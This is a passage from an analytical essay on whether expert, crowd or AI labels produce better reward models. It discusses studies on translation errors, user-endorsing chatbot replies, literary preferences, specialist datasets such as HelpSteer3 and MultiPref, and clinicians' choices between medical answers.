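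In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), 25 experts in language technology worked in groups of five to predict which of two ideas would do better on standard tests. A system built on a language model was right on 29 of the 45 pairs (64.4%) and beat the experts by a large margin. The figure is imprecise because there were so few pairs, and the pairs were chosen to be difficult. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports 77.1% accuracy on different pairs for a small model trained on the outcomes of past research. So, as Kahneman and Klein would expect in an environment with weak cues, there are patterns to learn, but a model trained on many recorded outcomes can learn them more easily than a researcher who sees a few. A researcher might still be the right person to notice that somebody has already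 tried an idea.

### Detection and taste

When experts and laypeople prefer different answers, the experts may have detected an error that the others missed, as when a pharmacist sees that the ibuprofen answer is dangerous. Both groups may also notice the same things but have different tastes, as when a poet prefers a plain line and other readers prefer a lush one.

An expert's label is more correct only when the expert detects something a non-expert would miss. An expert's taste may still be worth having, but it doesn't remove mistakes from the data. We can't distinguish detection from taste by measuring agreement among experts, because people who trained together may share tastes as easily as knowledge.

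### Translation errors

Translation offers the best evidence on error detection, because raters can point to the wrong words. Translation researchers also learned early that crowd ratings could be misleading. In 2018 a team used ratings from bilingual crowd workers to claim that machines had matched human translators on Chinese news. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) challenged that claim and described an earlier project in which crowd workers gave machine translations higher scores than professionals did and corrected very little.

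Freitag and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, then had crowd workers and professional translators rate the same translations on the same scale. Other professionals marked each error and how serious it was. The comparison covered ten sets of translations from English to German and ten from Chinese to English, including some by humans. These are some of the largest differences in rank:

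| Translation | Crowd | Professionals, same scale | Professionals marking errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, human paraphrase | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Chinese–English, second human translator | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Chinese–English, THUNLP system | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Chinese–English, DeepMind system | 3 | 8 | 8 |

Both groups of professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation. For German, their scores for the best and worst translations differed by 1.84 points, compared with 0.46 for the crowd. Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers favor literal translations, which are easier to check. That would explain why the crowd gave a low rank to the paraphrase, an existing translation that linguists had reworded as much as they could. The disagreement may not be only a matter of taste, since the professionals who marked errors found fewer serious ones in the paraphrase than in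 any machine translation.

Professionals may also find more errors simply because they take longer. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin et al., 2025), professional linguists marked errors in English–Russian translations from WMT, an annual translation competition. The linguists marked 4.66 errors per passage, compared with 0.65 for the competition's own annotators, but they also spent a median of 6.3 minutes on each passage, compared with 34 seconds. A third group, Russian speakers with good English who weren't required to have any training in translation, took about 2.5 minutes and marked 3.34 errors. Under slightly different instructions, this group marked almost as many major errors as the linguists.

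Counting marks doesn't show whether they are right, so *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026) checked other judges against two linguists' marks on 600 translations. The table shows how many of the linguists' severe marks each judge also made, how many of the judge's own severe marks matched the linguists', and how often the judge agreed with them about which of two translations was better.

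| Judge | Severe errors found | Severe marks confirmed | Better translation chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third linguist | 65.3% | 65.3% | 75.3% |
| Untrained bilinguals, two translations side by side | 55.7% | 63.2% | 68.0% |
| Untrained bilinguals, one translation at a time | 49.8% | 57.1% | 65.0% |
| WMT annotators | 26.6% | 62.8% | 42.7% |
| Three language models combined | 82.0% | 70.6% | 69.3% |

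When the WMT annotators marked a severe error, they were about as accurate as anyone else, but they missed nearly three quarters of the errors. These misses may also explain their low score for choosing the better translation, since an annotator who finds no errors in either translation has no basis for choosing between them.

The linguist and the bilinguals in the second row worked in the same way, so the ten-point gap between them is the fairest estimate of what professional training adds. It may be a little high, because the reference came from other linguists, who may share this linguist's tastes as well as knowledge. The bilinguals' lead over the WMT annotators was much larger than the linguist's lead over the bilinguals, so a developer might gain more by paying ordinary bilinguals to work carefully than by replacing them with linguists. The language models found more severe errors than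 the linguist did, but the linguist was better at choosing between translations.

### Replies that take the user's side

In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) looked for a problem that is harder to pinpoint. They collected about 3,000 Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice. GPT-5.6 answered each post three times, once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two other language models scored how much each reply soothed the user, offered a different way of seeing the situation, and endorsed the user's account of what had happened and who was to blame.

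The friend and the therapist both soothed users more than the default did. But the friend endorsed the user's account more and offered fewer new perspectives, while the therapist did the opposite. A warm reply could make a quarrel worse if it confirms the user's worst interpretation of it.

Ordinary people liked both versions about equally. Chi and colleagues asked 94 American adults to rate a sample of the replies for helpfulness from 0 to 4, and the averages were 2.87 for the friend, 2.78 for the therapist and 2.73 for the default. Such ratings would give a reward model almost no training signal against endorsement.

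The participants also often failed to notice endorsement when the researchers asked them to look for it. Two clinically trained raters from a university counselling programme independently checked 60 of the replies. Both found some form of endorsement in 30, and a majority of the lay raters found it in only 18 of those (60%). The lay raters more often noticed when a reply was soothing (86%), and they seldom reported endorsement where the experts had found none.

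This looks like detection, but the evidence is limited. With only 30 instances, the true rate could be between 42% and 75%. The test also included only endorsements that both experts had noticed, so it can't show how many a single expert would miss. A single expert might miss many, because the experts' kappa was only 0.40 for endorsement, compared with 0.80 for soothing. The average lay rating agreed with the average expert rating about as well as the experts agreed with each other, at 0.41, although averages have an advantage here. Each of the two language models reached about 0.64.

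Noticing that a reply endorses the user's view also doesn't show that the reply is worse. Someone whose employer has cheated them may need to hear that they are right to be angry. Chi and colleagues asked the experts to identify what the replies did, not which reply was better, and nobody followed up with real users to see how they felt later. Experts could therefore be more accurate than lay people at labeling whether a reply takes the user's side, but their overall preference would still depend on predicting how the reply will affect the user, and therapists rarely get to check such predictions.

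### Writers and general readers

The gap between experts and laypeople is much larger for literary prose. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers, nearly all from leading American graduate writing programmes, to write short passages in the style of 50 celebrated authors. They gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same task. The writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs of human and AI passages without knowing who had written them. The writers never judged their own work.

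The results are odds ratios, which divide the odds that the AI passage won by the odds that the human passage won. This is the square of the ordinary odds that the AI passage won. The writers' ratio for quality was 0.13, which means they chose the AI passage about 27% of the time, more often than ordinary odds of 0.13 would imply. The table converts all the ratios in this way.

| Readers and question | AI chosen, plain prompt | Kappa | AI chosen, after fine-tuning | Kappa |
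|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writers, closeness to the author's style | 29% | 0.58 | 74% | 0.54 |
| Writers, quality | 27% | 0.41 | 58% | 0.67 |
| General readers, closeness to the author's style | 51% | 0.10 | 80% | 0.26 |
| General readers, quality | 57% | 0.08 | 70% | 0.12 |

When the AI was given a plain prompt, the writers clearly preferred human prose, while general readers saw no difference in style and slightly preferred the AI's writing for quality. The writers also agreed with each other far more, perhaps because they had learned a shared standard in similar classrooms. General readers agreed barely more often than chance. Chakrabarty and colleagues had expected this low agreement because ordinary readers' tastes vary, but careless reading would also produce it.

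After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on each author's complete works, the writers switched to preferring the AI passages. They chose them for quality 58% of the time, so they had not been choosing human writing just because a human wrote it. Before fine-tuning, the writers tended to reject passages that an AI detector flagged, and the density of clichés explained about 16% of that effect. General readers had not minded the flagged passages much. After fine-tuning, the detector flagged only 3% of the AI passages, down from 97%.

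A reward model trained on the writers' earlier choices would probably learn to penalise clichés and other habits of 2024 chatbots. That might be useful for a while, but those choices would be a poor guide to which of two cliché-free passages is better.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports the same reversal. Experts preferred human writing in 82.7% of cases when the AI was given plain prompts, but preferred AI writing in 62% after it was fine-tuned. The 131 lay judges preferred AI writing in both conditions. This was probably not an independent replication, since it also involved 28 writers and 50 authors and used the same design. It does add the judges' reasons: lay judges mostly mentioned flow, clarity and whether a passage was easy to follow, while experts wrote about narrative voice, imagery, syntax and how well a passage conveyed a character's inner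 life.

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, found a similar division without asking readers for reasons. They took 1,471 stories from five earlier studies and measured 17 features of each, such as sentence length, variety of topics and changes in emotional tone. They fitted a separate model to each of 101 readers, much as Goldberg had modelled each of his clinicians, to see which features best predicted that reader's choices. The readers fell into two groups. One, mostly laypeople, put more weight on sentence structure, vocabulary and readability, while the other, mostly critics and writers, favoured varied themes, rhythm and shifts in feeling.

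These look like differences in taste. Psychologists could calculate whether other weights would work better than those Goldberg's clinicians used, but nobody can do that for the critics, because there is no correct weight for rhythm. Some of the difference in weights could also come from the stories, since the study doesn't fully separate the effects of readers and texts. Business students preferred AI stories 58% of the time and one group of literary experts only 2%, but the students were comparing them with the work of average writers and the experts with stories from *The New Yorker*.

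### A test for telling them apart

A developer can directly measure how well annotators detect errors by planting some. The developer takes a sound answer about a medicine and makes a copy in which the dose is ten times too high. The developer then pairs each version with the same rival answer and shows the two pairs to different annotators, so that nobody sees both versions. Crowd annotators might choose the sound version over its rival 60% of the time and the dangerous version 55% of the time, while pharmacists choose them 60% and 10% of the time. The error would then have lowered the pharmacists' preference by 50 points and the crowd's by 5. Taste couldn't explain that difference, because both versions are written in the same style.

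Planted errors may be easier to spot than the ones chatbots make, so the developer should also test real disagreements. It can collect pairs where most experts prefer one answer and most crowd annotators the other. An expert then writes a sentence or two naming the decisive flaw in the answer the crowd prefers, and the developer shows this note to new crowd annotators without saying who wrote it. If the flaw is real, many of them should be able to see it once they read the note. Kahneman and Klein observe that weaker chess players could recognise the insights of players like Kasparov when led through them, though they couldn't have found those moves themselves.

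Some annotators will believe any confident note, however, so a separate group should see an equally confident note about an invented flaw in the same answer. Both groups should be free to look things up. Suppose that 30% of crowd annotators choose the experts' answer to medical questions without a note, 40% with a false note and 80% with a real one. The real note is then 40 percentage points more persuasive than the false one. If the figures for poems are 30%, 43% and 45%, annotators are mostly deferring to the note, and the experts' preference is probably a matter of taste. With 200 disputed pairs and three votes on each, chance would typically shift the difference between real and false notes by about 3 points, or somewhat more because votes on the same pair are related. The 2-point difference for poems would therefore be indistinguishable from zero.

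The test can miss real errors, because a layperson may not be able to follow an explanation of why a proof fails, even with time to look things up. Another expert should therefore check the claim without knowing which answer the first one preferred. The test can also count a difference in taste as an error. A reader who hadn't noticed the clichés in a story may start to dislike them once somebody points them out. In that case the expert's label predicts what readers would prefer after a closer look, which could be worth paying for, but it doesn't show that the readers who enjoyed the story were mistaken.

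## Have expert labels produced better reward models?

Even if experts notice errors that other people miss, their labels won't necessarily produce a better reward model. The errors may be too rare in the training data to matter, or the language model that the reward model starts from may already encode what the experts know. Ordinary annotators might also do nearly as well with a search engine and clearer instructions. To find out, researchers have to train reward models on expert and non-expert labels and compare them.

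### The experiment that would settle it

Suppose a developer collects 10,000 questions about medicines and two answers to each. Pharmacists and crowd annotators separately label every pair, with the same instructions, tools and time. The developer then trains two reward models from the same language model, one on the pharmacists' labels and one on the crowd's. Any consistent difference between the two reward models must come from who labelled the pairs.

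If each group labels each pair once, the experiment would show whose labels are better without accounting for their price. To find out which group is better value, the developer should also run a version that spends the same amount on each. If pharmacists charge five times as much per label, the crowd could label each pair five times or label five times as many pairs.

The test set needs correct answers that come from neither group of annotators, such as pairs in which the developer has inserted a wrong dose into one response. Otherwise the test would favor the reward model trained by the same kind of annotators who labelled the test set.

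No published study seems to have done all this. The closest ones also change the questions, instructions, filtering or number of labels, and any of these changes could explain their results.

Evidence suggests that expert and crowd labels differ. *Style Over Substance* (2023) compared how experts and crowd annotators rated answers containing factual errors. The crowd's ratings gave short correct answers an Elo score of 963 and short answers with several major errors 955, which means the correct answer would win only about 51% of comparisons. The experts were good at spotting the errors, though they missed some. They also preferred longer answers more strongly than the crowd did, so a reward model trained on their labels might judge facts better but be more biased toward long answers. The study was about evaluating chatbots, and it doesn't show how either set of labels would affect training.

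### Labels from scientists and programmers

Nvidia has trained reward models on specialists' labels alone, using a dataset of 40,476 pairs divided into general questions, science and mathematics (STEM), code, and languages other than English. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) required STEM annotators to have a relevant degree, code annotators to have worked in software engineering, and language annotators to be fluent. All of them could search the internet but not use language models.

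The team trained reward models on single sections and on combinations, all starting from Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. It tested them on RM-Bench, where the wrong answer is often a copy of a good one with an error inserted, and on JudgeBench, which pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one. Neither test depends on the opinions of the people who labelled the training data. The table gives the percentage of pairs each reward model got right.

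| Labels used | Pairs collected | RM-Bench, maths | RM-Bench, code | RM-Bench, overall | JudgeBench, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | 79.8 | 63.1 | 77.1 | 69.7 |
| STEM | 4,918 | 79.9 | 68.5 | 78.4 | 68.9 |
| Code | 8,857 | 71.4 | 65.5 | 73.5 | 72.0 |
| Other languages | 8,063 | 82.4 | 66.8 | 82.4 | 69.4 |
| General, STEM and code | 32,413 | 84.5 | 69.3 | 79.9 | 73.7 |
| All four | 40,476 | 82.7 | 66.1 | 78.5 | 68.9 |

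The comparison between general and STEM labels is the fairest because Wang and colleagues took both sets of questions from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and hired both groups of annotators through Scale AI. The reward model trained on STEM labels had about a quarter as many pairs, yet it scored slightly higher on RM-Bench and only slightly lower on JudgeBench, where the gap was three questions out of 350. So each STEM pair seems to have been more useful than each general pair.

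That could be because the annotators had degrees, or because reward models learn more from scientific questions, whoever labels them. No general annotators labelled the STEM questions, so the second explanation can't be ruled out. The stricter entry requirements may also have selected people who were more careful, not just more knowledgeable. The scores don't fit the expertise explanation especially well, since the two reward models tied on maths and the STEM model had its biggest lead on code.

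Adding the STEM and code sections to the general one raised the JudgeBench score by 4 points, to 73.7%, but it also increased the amount of data by about three quarters, and nobody tried adding the same number of general pairs instead. The results of removing sections from the full dataset are no clearer. Removing the STEM pairs lowered the RM-Bench score by 1.4 points and raised the JudgeBench score by 1.4, and removing the general pairs had almost the same effect.

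The software engineers' labels produced the lowest JudgeBench coding score of the three English sections. The reward model trained on them got 54.8% of the coding pairs right, compared with 59.5% for general labels and 66.7% for STEM labels. JudgeBench has only 42 coding pairs, so these differences amount to a few pairs. The labeling criteria may also explain the low score, because the engineers were instructed to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, while the tests measure only correctness. A developer who wants experts for their knowledge of what works can lose much of that benefit by asking them to judge more than whether the code works.

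The reward model trained on the language section had the best RM-Bench score, for reasons that probably have little to do with expertise. It had apparently learned less of a preference for length from its annotators' choices than the model trained on the three English sections. When both answers were concise, each model chose the correct one about 85% of the time. When the wrong answer was longer, accuracy fell to 59.8% for the model trained on the English sections, but only to 78.3% for the one trained on the language section.

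This advantage disappeared when Wang and colleagues used the reward models to train a chatbot. The chatbot initially scored 62.4 on Arena Hard, a set of difficult requests. Its score rose to 69.8 with the language reward model, 87.0 with the English one, and 80.7 with an older reward model trained on Nvidia's previous dataset. The specialists may have contributed to the improvement from 80.7 to 87.0, but the older reward model also started from a different language model and was trained on far fewer pairs.

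In the published data, specialists didn't agree with each other more than general annotators did. Weighted kappa was 0.894 for STEM, 0.897 for code and 0.896 for general questions. Wang and colleagues attribute the high agreement to recruiting strictly, removing annotators who performed badly, and filtering out outlying verdicts and disputed pairs. Similar filtering also raised kappa sharply in Nvidia's previous dataset, so it probably accounts for most of the agreement here too.

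Filtering could even remove some of the expertise the specialists were hired for. Suppose four chemists compare two answers, and only one notices that following answer A would produce a toxic gas. The other three slightly prefer A. The procedure keeps the three verdicts that are closest together, so it discards the verdict of the only chemist who noticed the danger.

Wang and colleagues also argue that specialists' labels must be valuable because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI still hire specialists despite having the strongest language models. The hiring shows only that these companies expect a benefit. Some of the specialists may be writing questions or testing finished models, and hiring them doesn't show what a reward model would have learned from cheaper labels. Claims by companies that sell expert labels don't show this either, and those companies have a financial interest in the answer.

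### Two experts and two crowd annotators

The MultiPref dataset has most of what the ideal experiment needs. Two experts with graduate degrees in a relevant subject and two crowd annotators labelled each of its 10,461 pairs. Someone could train one reward model on an expert's label for each pair and another on a crowd annotator's label.

In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) used MultiPref to test whether a reward model could learn more if its training included how strongly annotators agreed. For each pair, they picked one of the four labels at random to train on, so experts and crowd annotators contributed equally to every reward model.

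To measure agreement among four annotators, they counted a clear preference as 1 and a slight preference as 0.5, took the difference between the two answers' totals, and divided by four. If three annotators clearly prefer answer B and one slightly prefers A, agreement is (3 − 0.5)/4 = 0.625. If all four slightly prefer B, it is 0.5. During training, the method ranks four or five pairs by agreement and trains the reward model to give pairs with more agreement a larger gap in scores.

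This raised the average score on RewardBench 2, a newer and harder version of RewardBench, from 52.6% to 55.6%. The new method also matched the ordinary Bradley-Terry method with about 30% fewer pairs. But it used four labels per pair to measure agreement, while the ordinary method used one, so it needed about 2.8 times as many labels (0.7 × 4) and saves no money if labels are the main cost.

The improvement seems to have come from using agreement to order the pairs, not simply from having four labels. When Kaufmann and colleagues kept the ordinary method but replaced the single label with the average opinion of all four annotators, the RewardBench 2 score fell by 0.4 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

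None of this shows whether the experts' labels were better. MultiPref's own test labels wouldn't show it either, since they are majority votes of the same mixed groups. RewardBench 2 would be a fairer test because its labels come from elsewhere.

A researcher would need to repeat the training many times, though. Kaufmann and colleagues trained with the ordinary method 30 times, each time with newly selected pairs and labels, and the RewardBench 2 scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. Two such runs would differ by about 3 points on average, even if the same people did the labelling. Nvidia's larger model and dataset may vary less, but the gaps of one or two points in the table above are weak evidence. With 30 runs on expert labels and 30 on crowd labels, a researcher could reliably detect a difference of about 2 points.

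MultiPref contains plenty of disagreement for such a study to explain. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that annotators' preferences diverged on about 39% of the pairs, and that weighted kappa was only 0.268, compared with 0.389 for unfiltered labels from Nvidia's previous dataset. If the disagreement is mostly between experts and crowd annotators, the two groups probably have different standards. If it is just as common within each group, choosing experts may not help much.

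*RE-PO* (2025) estimated how reliable each of MultiPref's 227 annotators was. Its method scores a label higher when the language model in training also favors the chosen answer, and an annotator's reliability is the average score of their labels. Most annotators scored close to 1, but some scored much lower whatever the researchers assumed at the start. The published distributions combine experts and crowd annotators. Even separate figures would be hard to interpret, because an expert who correctly rejected answers that most people liked would look unreliable.

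### The same annotators with better tools

How annotators work can matter as much as who they are. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked the same people to check three similar batches of preference data. For one batch, the annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers. For another, they also saw a language model's notes on the type of task, the qualities the user probably wanted and how to judge that particular pair. For the third, they followed a detailed procedure and had outside tools as well. They had to check facts with a search engine and have a language model run code, but they made the final decision themselves.

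The starting reward model averaged 71.0 across several benchmarks. Adding the first batch raised its score by 0.4 points, the second by 1.1 and the third by 3.2. Before anyone checked the batches, reward models trained on them had scored within 0.6 points of each other, so the gain of 0.4 could easily be chance, though the gain of 3.2 probably isn't.

So better information and tools added nearly 3 points without any change in the annotators. Projects that hire experts often change the working conditions too, since someone paying $200 for a comparison has good reason to write careful instructions and check the results. If the reward model then improves, the developer may credit the experts for gains that came from the better procedure.

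Experts also need good instructions. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models that judge answers about images, researchers paid $250 an hour to experts, including specialists in each of 30 academic subjects. They still struggled to get the experts to agree on which answers were correct. One of the main improvements came from telling the experts to focus on major errors and omissions.

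Crowd annotators with good tools could therefore compete with experts much better than the usual crowd annotators, who get little more than two answers to compare. But tools only help people who know what to look up. Someone who has never heard of drug interactions might check that ibuprofen relieves back pain, find that it does, and choose the dangerous answer with more confidence.

### AI labels in place of experts

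Developers can also use a language model to label the data. Gehrmann argues that reward models and other automatic measures often outperform non-expert raters already, so only the best human labels can improve them further. If so, developers should compare experts with AI models more than with non-experts.

In the Skywork experiments, AI labels alone were a poor substitute for human ones. The reward model improved by only 0.1 points when language models filtered a batch of data, and by 2.3 points when human annotators filtered it. Showing the language models similar pairs that humans had already labelled raised the AI-only result by 0.9 points. Liu and colleagues suspect that their AI judges weren't good enough, and newer ones would probably do better.

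For the final system, humans and AI models worked together on about a million pairs, and then AI models and reward models selected tens of millions more without further human help. The selection mattered. In an early version of the project, training on an extra 12 million unchecked pairs didn't improve on the starting model, but checked pairs kept improving it. More data would have averaged out random mistakes, so the unchecked labels probably had consistent errors, or too few of them added new information.

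One of the resulting reward models, with 8 billion parameters, beat every earlier open reward model on all seven benchmarks. But Liu and colleagues don't describe their annotators as specialists, so the result is evidence for careful human checking in general rather than for expertise.

*Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (Zhang, Eack and Chen, 2025) compares AI labels with experts more directly, in counselling. To build a dataset called PsyCoPref, the team collected messages from people seeking help and had four language models reply to each. They worked with specialists in social work and psychiatry to develop seven principles for judging the replies, such as empathy and encouraging the person to reflect. GPT-4o then scored every reply from 1 to 5 on each principle, and two replies became a training pair if their average scores differed by at least one point.

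Two therapists then labelled 200 of the pairs. They agreed with each other on 174, and one agreed with GPT-4o on 184 and the other on 170. If nobody recorded a tie, these totals imply that GPT-4o made the same choice on 164 (94%) of the 174 pairs where the therapists agreed. A single therapist's label would have added very little to GPT-4o's on pairs like these.

But Zhang and colleagues had removed pairs of replies with similar scores, which are the hardest for experts to compare and where a therapist's knowledge might have been most useful. The therapists might also share some preferences with GPT-4o that don't help clients, such as a liking for warm language, and no one followed up with clients to check.

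The results of training on the AI labels are less impressive than they look, because GPT-4o both supplied the labels and judged the tests. A small reward model agreed with GPT-4o about which reply was better in 98.1% of test pairs, again with close pairs removed, which shows that it had learned to imitate GPT-4o. A chatbot trained on the data beat GPT-4o's own replies 87% of the time, but its win rate fell to 77% when both had to write replies of similar length.

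RewardBench, a test that GPT-4o didn't label for this project, provides somewhat better evidence. When Zhang and colleagues added the counselling pairs to an Nvidia dataset of general questions, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.6% to 86.1% for one reward model and from 86.6% to 87.2% for a larger one. The AI labels were evidently useful outside counselling, but the comparison doesn't show whether therapists' labels would have been more useful.

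### Mathematical steps and research proposals

Automatic labels can fail even when there is a correct answer to check against. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, compares ways to label individual steps of a mathematical solution. In one common automatic method, a language model finishes the solution many times from a given step, and the step counts as good if enough attempts reach the right final answer. This method can approve a wrong step, because an attempt can correct the mistake or reach the right answer by luck.

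Reward models trained on labels based only on where the reasoning led were worse at finding mistaken steps than those trained on labels from humans or from a language model that read the steps. This favors having judges check the reasoning itself. It doesn't isolate the effect of expertise, because the human labels came from an existing dataset with different problems, and the study didn't compare mathematicians with other people.

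AI models do much worse at matching experts when there is nothing to check. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had language models choose between the two AI safety research proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model matched the experts' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. With so few pairs, a model that guessed at random would score 60% or more about one time in thirty, and the best of several guessing models would do so more often. Sarah Wang repeated the test with three newer models in November 2026. Two scored near chance and one scored below it.

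So a developer who wants a reward model to reflect these experts' views about research can't yet get the labels from a language model. It's unclear whether those views are right, because the experts' choices weren't checked against how the projects turned out, and researchers have a poor record of predicting that. A model that disagrees with the experts may therefore lack their judgment or only their tastes.

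### A small set of trusted labels

Developers can combine a small number of good labels with a large number of cheap ones. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) used a small trusted set to decide how much each pair in a larger dataset should count. They trained a reward model on the large dataset and calculated how its performance on the trusted pairs would change if each training pair counted slightly more or less. They then adjusted the pairs' weights and trained again.

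Most of their data came from Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots. One of the trusted sets is called "Expert" because its questions are sophisticated and specialised. Arena's visitors supplied the labels, so the results on that set are not evidence about expert annotators.

Driss and colleagues also had Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, label the same pairs as the visitors. Without weighting, a reward model trained on 45,000 human labels did better than one trained on 110,000 AI labels, and combining the two sets did not improve on the human labels alone. With weighting, the model trained on AI labels came much closer to the one trained on human labels, and a model trained on both did best. But the test labels apparently came from Arena visitors too, so the human labels may have done better partly because they reflected the same visitors' tastes rather than because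 they were more accurate.

A second trusted set is more relevant to the question of expert labels. It contains pairs about mathematics, science and code, including some from Nvidia's specialist annotators and others with answers that a program had checked. When Driss and colleagues trained on 155,577 Arena pairs without weighting, the average penalty on unseen pairs of this kind was 0.663, about the same as giving the better answer a 52% chance every time. Guessing, which gives each answer a 50% chance, would score 0.693. Weighting reduced the penalty to 0.557, equivalent to a 57% chance.

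The training labels still came from the visitors. The trusted set only changed how much each label counted, probably by giving more weight to relevant questions as well as to better judgments. The method can make more use of visitors who happened to know the answer, but it can't add knowledge that none of them had.

However many trusted pairs were available, Driss and colleagues got the best results by setting aside 250 to calculate the weights and adding the rest to the training data. This worked better than using every trusted pair for training. A developer with a limited budget for pharmacists could likewise use some of the pharmacists' labels to find out which of the crowd's labels to trust. Nobody has tested whether 250 labels from pharmacists would do this better than 250 from careful crowd annotators.

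## Should experts give one overall verdict or rate each part?

Most preference projects ask an expert for one verdict on each pair of answers. A developer could instead ask for separate ratings of accuracy, safety and clarity, and combine them with a formula. The classic argument for this comes from Hillel Einhorn's 1972 study of Hodgkin's disease. Pathologists' overall ratings of severity failed to predict survival, but a formula fitted to the features they had coded did predict it.

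Dawes notes that some of the pathologists' overall ratings correlated slightly with survival in the wrong direction. Dawes and colleagues report that the formula had a modest but significant relationship with survival, even though it used only the pathologists' nine ratings, while the pathologists could see the whole slide. Einhorn concluded that experts should make the measurements and a rule should combine them.

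Developers can't copy this method directly, because Einhorn knew how long each patient had lived and could use that to find the weights. Most chatbot answers have no equivalent of survival time. Splitting the judgment into parts can still help, because in most of the studies Dawes reviewed, formulas that used the judges' own weights, or equal weights, predicted better than the judges' overall verdicts.

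It can also be hard to separate measuring from combining, as Dawes and colleagues point out. A pharmacist who rates the "safety" of an answer has already weighed the dose, the interactions and what the patient is likely to do. Narrower features are easier to measure, but only if people can see them. *Inter-observer variation in the histopathological reporting of Hodgkin's disease* (Holman, Matz and colleagues, 1983) found that nine pathologists classifying cases of the disease had comparatively little difficulty agreeing on whether nodules and one distinctive type of cell were present.

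The overall verdict may still be worth collecting. *Making decisions from an interview* (Ganzach, Kluger and Klayman, 2000) used a large database of structured interviews that could be compared with a relevant outcome. A formula that combined ratings of separate qualities predicted the outcome more accurately than the overall judgments did, but using both was more accurate than using either alone. The overall judgments must therefore have contained useful information that the separate ratings missed.

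### Do clinicians choose the safer answer?

In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) collected overall choices and separate ratings from the same clinicians. More than 736 clinicians from over 28 countries made 26,804 choices between chatbot answers without knowing which model had written them. They also scored answers from −2 to +2 on qualities such as harmlessness and accuracy, with negative scores for clinically meaningful failures. The paper concludes that clinicians' choices are a poor guide to safety.

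The most direct evidence comes from a subset of 5,168 pairs with complete ratings. The table shows the scores clinicians had given to the answers they chose and to the ones they rejected.

| Quality | Chosen answer scored higher | Same score | Chosen answer scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% |
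| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% |

The clinicians in Elhassan and colleagues' study very rarely preferred an answer they considered more dangerous. When they gave the two answers different scores for harmlessness, they chose the safer one about 93% of the time. When the accuracy scores differed, they chose the more accurate answer about 97% of the time. Elhassan and colleagues emphasise that the chosen answer was no safer than the other in 46.0% of pairs, but in almost all of these the two answers had the same harmlessness score.

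Even the 93% may be too high, because the same person made the choice and gave the scores. A clinician who likes an answer may score it higher on everything, including safety. Scores from a second clinician who hadn't seen the choice would be a better test.

The ties show a weakness of overall choices. A clinician does no harm by picking the clearer of two safe answers, but when both are dangerous, the clinician still has to pick one, and a reward model learns only that the chosen answer was better. A score of −2 for each answer would record that both failed.

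Elhassan and colleagues also tried to predict the clinicians' choices from different sets of ratings, using a pseudo-*R*² that is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. Accuracy and harmlessness together scored 0.551, while what they call surface features (length, clarity and completeness) scored 0.588. The difference is small. Under the reward model's usual penalty, these scores are equivalent to always giving the clinician's actual choice a 73% and a 75% chance, respectively.

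"Surface" is also a misleading name for this group. Clinicians rated clarity and completeness themselves, and an incomplete answer about ibuprofen could kill someone if it leaves out the bleeding risk. The two groups overlap heavily, since using all the features together raised the pseudo-*R*² only to 0.731. Adding surface features to the safety ratings raised it by about 0.18, and adding safety ratings to the surface features raised it by about 0.14. So clinicians seem to care about presentation and thoroughness as well as safety, but these figures don't show that polish distracts them from danger.

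The paper's comparison of whole models is weaker evidence. Clinicians' favourite model, GPT-OSS-120B, failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, compared with 7.2% for the runner-up, Gemini 2.5 Flash. But clinicians in different specialties tested different models on different cases. Across all models, the failure rate for harmlessness rose from 22.0% on short cases to 36.9% on longer ones, so a harder set of cases could account for the whole gap. Clinicians tested only five of the 12 ranked models on images of heart traces, where 86.9% of answers failed on accuracy.

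In *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 357 clinicians put their own questions to two randomly chosen models, picked the better reply, and were asked for their reasons. They made 1,571 choices and gave a reason for 153 of them. About a third of the reasons concerned depth and detail, and about a fifth concerned accuracy.

This fits the ties in the previous table. If two answers seem equally accurate, a clinician has to choose on some other basis. The choices therefore don't show that accuracy matters less to clinicians than detail, especially since clinicians gave no reason for more than 90% of them.

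The replies clinicians preferred in *MedArena* were longer, with a median of 4,386 characters compared with 3,804 for the others. Once the researchers accounted for which model wrote the reply and how it was formatted, bold text and lists had a significant effect but length did not. Adjusting for style hardly changed the overall ranking of the models, although it moved the top model to third place. A reward model trained on these choices could still learn to score replies higher for bold text, which a language model can easily add.

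### Rating an answer sentence by sentence

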